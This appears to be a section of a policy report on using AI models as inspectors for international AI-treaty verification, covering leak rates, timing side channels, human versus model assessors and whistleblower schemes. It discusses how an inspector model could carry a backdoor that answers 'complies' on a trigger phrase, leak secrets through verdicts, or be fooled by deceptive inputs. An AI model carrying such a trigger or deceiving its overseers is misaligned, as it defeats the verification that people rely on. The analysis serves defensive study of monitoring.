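The accuracy score measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one. If the correct answer is "ninth century" and the model writes "during ninth century", it scores 0.8, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that one answer in five is wrong. On the other two tasks, the defended models scored between 0.62 and 0.69. Larger models would probably do better, but none of the tasks involved judging whether code or documents complied with a rule.

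A leak rate of 2 per cent is still high for state secrets. If each hostile question has an independent 2 per cent chance of success, a hundred of them have an 87 per cent chance of extracting at least one secret. The true rate may also be higher than the rate in the table, because Duddu and He used Qwen3-8B both to stop paraphrased leaks and to count the ones that got through. If the model failed to detect a paraphrased leak the first time, it could also miss it when counting.

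An inspector that can answer only "complies" or "violates" avoids much of this problem, since neither word can contain a name. The data's owner also would not have to identify the secrets beforehand, as the prototype's defences require. Identifying them is easy for names and dates but hard for the idea behind a new training method.

Like the assessor's flag, a model's answer can leak information through its timing, because longer answers take longer to write. Duddu and He prevented this by making the model pad every answer to the same length.

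An answer about a document took 2 to 3 seconds to produce. Checking it took another 8.6 seconds, and rewriting it, when necessary, took another 29.4. Proving which model had run on which inputs added less than 0.2 per cent. The database task took much longer because the model had to read every record to conceal which ones mattered. At about two seconds per record, one pass through 100,000 records would take more than two days, and Duddu and He consider their method impractical for larger databases.

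Their design also assumes that everyone trusts the chip makers, and it doesn't try to stop attackers from extracting secrets by measuring the hardware from outside. Two hostile states would have to deal with both problems.

### People and models as inspectors

If the erasure works, an AI inspector is better than a person at keeping secrets, and it can read far more. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, covers 30 million words a year. A training set of 15 trillion tokens contains roughly 11 trillion words, so that person would need about 370,000 years to read it. A model with 8 billion parameters could read it all with about 2.4 × 10²³ operations, at two per parameter per token. That is less than 3 per cent of the computing needed to train a 100-billion-parameter model on the same text.

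Human assessors may be less likely than AI assessors to make the same mistakes as one another. If three assessors are each right 90 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority verdict is right about 97 per cent of the time. Three copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a vote among them adds little.

The Prover may also be able to practise on the model. Shumailov and colleagues warn that using an open model, whose weights anyone can download, lets opponents prepare deceptive inputs in advance, which is much harder against a human assessor. But human assessors get tired, and a state can bribe or threaten them.

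People are easier to hold responsible than an AI inspector. The Banbury staff answered to a managing director, the board and the auditors, and an assessor can be asked to explain a strange decision. For an AI inspector, attestation can show which model processed which file and what the output was. If the Prover has kept the file, the parties can run the inspection again. But a second run confirms only that the model produced that verdict, and blame for a bad verdict would fall on the people who approved the model.

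Neither a person nor a model can settle the meaning of an unclear rule just by reading the code. Someone needs the authority to decide, as GCHQ had in Banbury. Two states could agree in advance to accept a model's verdicts as binding, as they could with a panel of arbitrators, but it's hard to imagine a major power giving up an important AI project because of a model's verdict. A more plausible arrangement would let the model decide clear cases and send unclear ones to a joint commission. The commission would need some information about each case, but a general description might be enough without the code itself.

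### Whose model?

Each side would also distrust a model trained by the other. The Verifier might worry that the Prover had trained its model to answer "complies" whenever the code contained a certain phrase. The Prover might worry that the Verifier's model would report false violations or leak secrets through its verdicts. Shumailov and colleagues assume that someone has already checked the model for backdoors, but Goldwasser's results show that, at least for some kinds of model, even a full inspection can miss one.

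A model from a neutral country might arouse less suspicion, though its developer could have interests of its own. The two sides could also train a model together and record every step, but that would be slow and expensive.

Another possibility is to run two AI inspectors on the same record, one supplied by the Prover and one by the Verifier. If both results are "complies", the Verifier can rely on its own model's result. The Prover can't blame the Verifier's model for a "violates" result that its own model also gave. Human assessors would handle the disagreements, which would make up 9.5 per cent of cases if each model is wrong in 5 per cent, independently of the other.

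A dishonest side could supply a model that always answers in its favour. The other side could expose this by mixing in test files whose correct verdict is known. However the Verifier's model was trained, it can't leak more than one bit per verdict if the machine outputs only the verdict and releases it at a fixed time.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Employees may know things that reading the code would not reveal, such as the location of an undeclared data centre or an order to keep a training run out of the logs. They may also know why a programmer wrote a suspicious piece of code. Nuclear inspectors from the IAEA can interview staff for similar reasons.

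Harack and colleagues point out that an interview helps only if the person knows about a violation and is willing to reveal it. A treaty could require staff to tell the truth, but that alone wouldn't make them do it. An engineer may also accidentally reveal a secret unrelated to the rule during an interview. Harack and colleagues therefore expect states to reject thorough interviews when the stakes are high, though interviews could work well when the stakes are low.

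They also describe a more structured whistleblower programme. The Prover would guarantee that a certain group of employees knew the relevant facts. Each member would regularly travel to a neutral place where they could report violations in private. Those who did might receive permanent sanctuary abroad with their families. Alternatively, many employees could answer over several days through a computer system that would publish only the combined result. Each person might contribute a single bit, which would protect both the Prover's secrets and the person's identity.

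The chance that someone reports a violation depends heavily on how many people know about it. If 200 people know and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 98 per cent. If the Prover tells only ten loyal people, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance falls to 5 per cent. The Verifier also couldn't treat a single report as proof, because it might be false. If each of 200 people in an honest organisation has a 0.5 per cent chance of making a false report, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent.

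A closed state has many ways to defeat such a programme. It can hide the violation from the group, choose loyal members, or threaten their relatives. It can also convince them that it will identify anyone who talks, or that it will punish everyone if one person does. To rule out coercion, the Verifier would have to show that no such threat had been made anywhere, which Harack and colleagues consider probably impossible.

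In their RAND-led study, Baker and colleagues are more willing to rely on interviews and whistleblowers. Harack and colleagues assume that whistleblower programmes can help in relatively open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not in armed forces or secret government projects.
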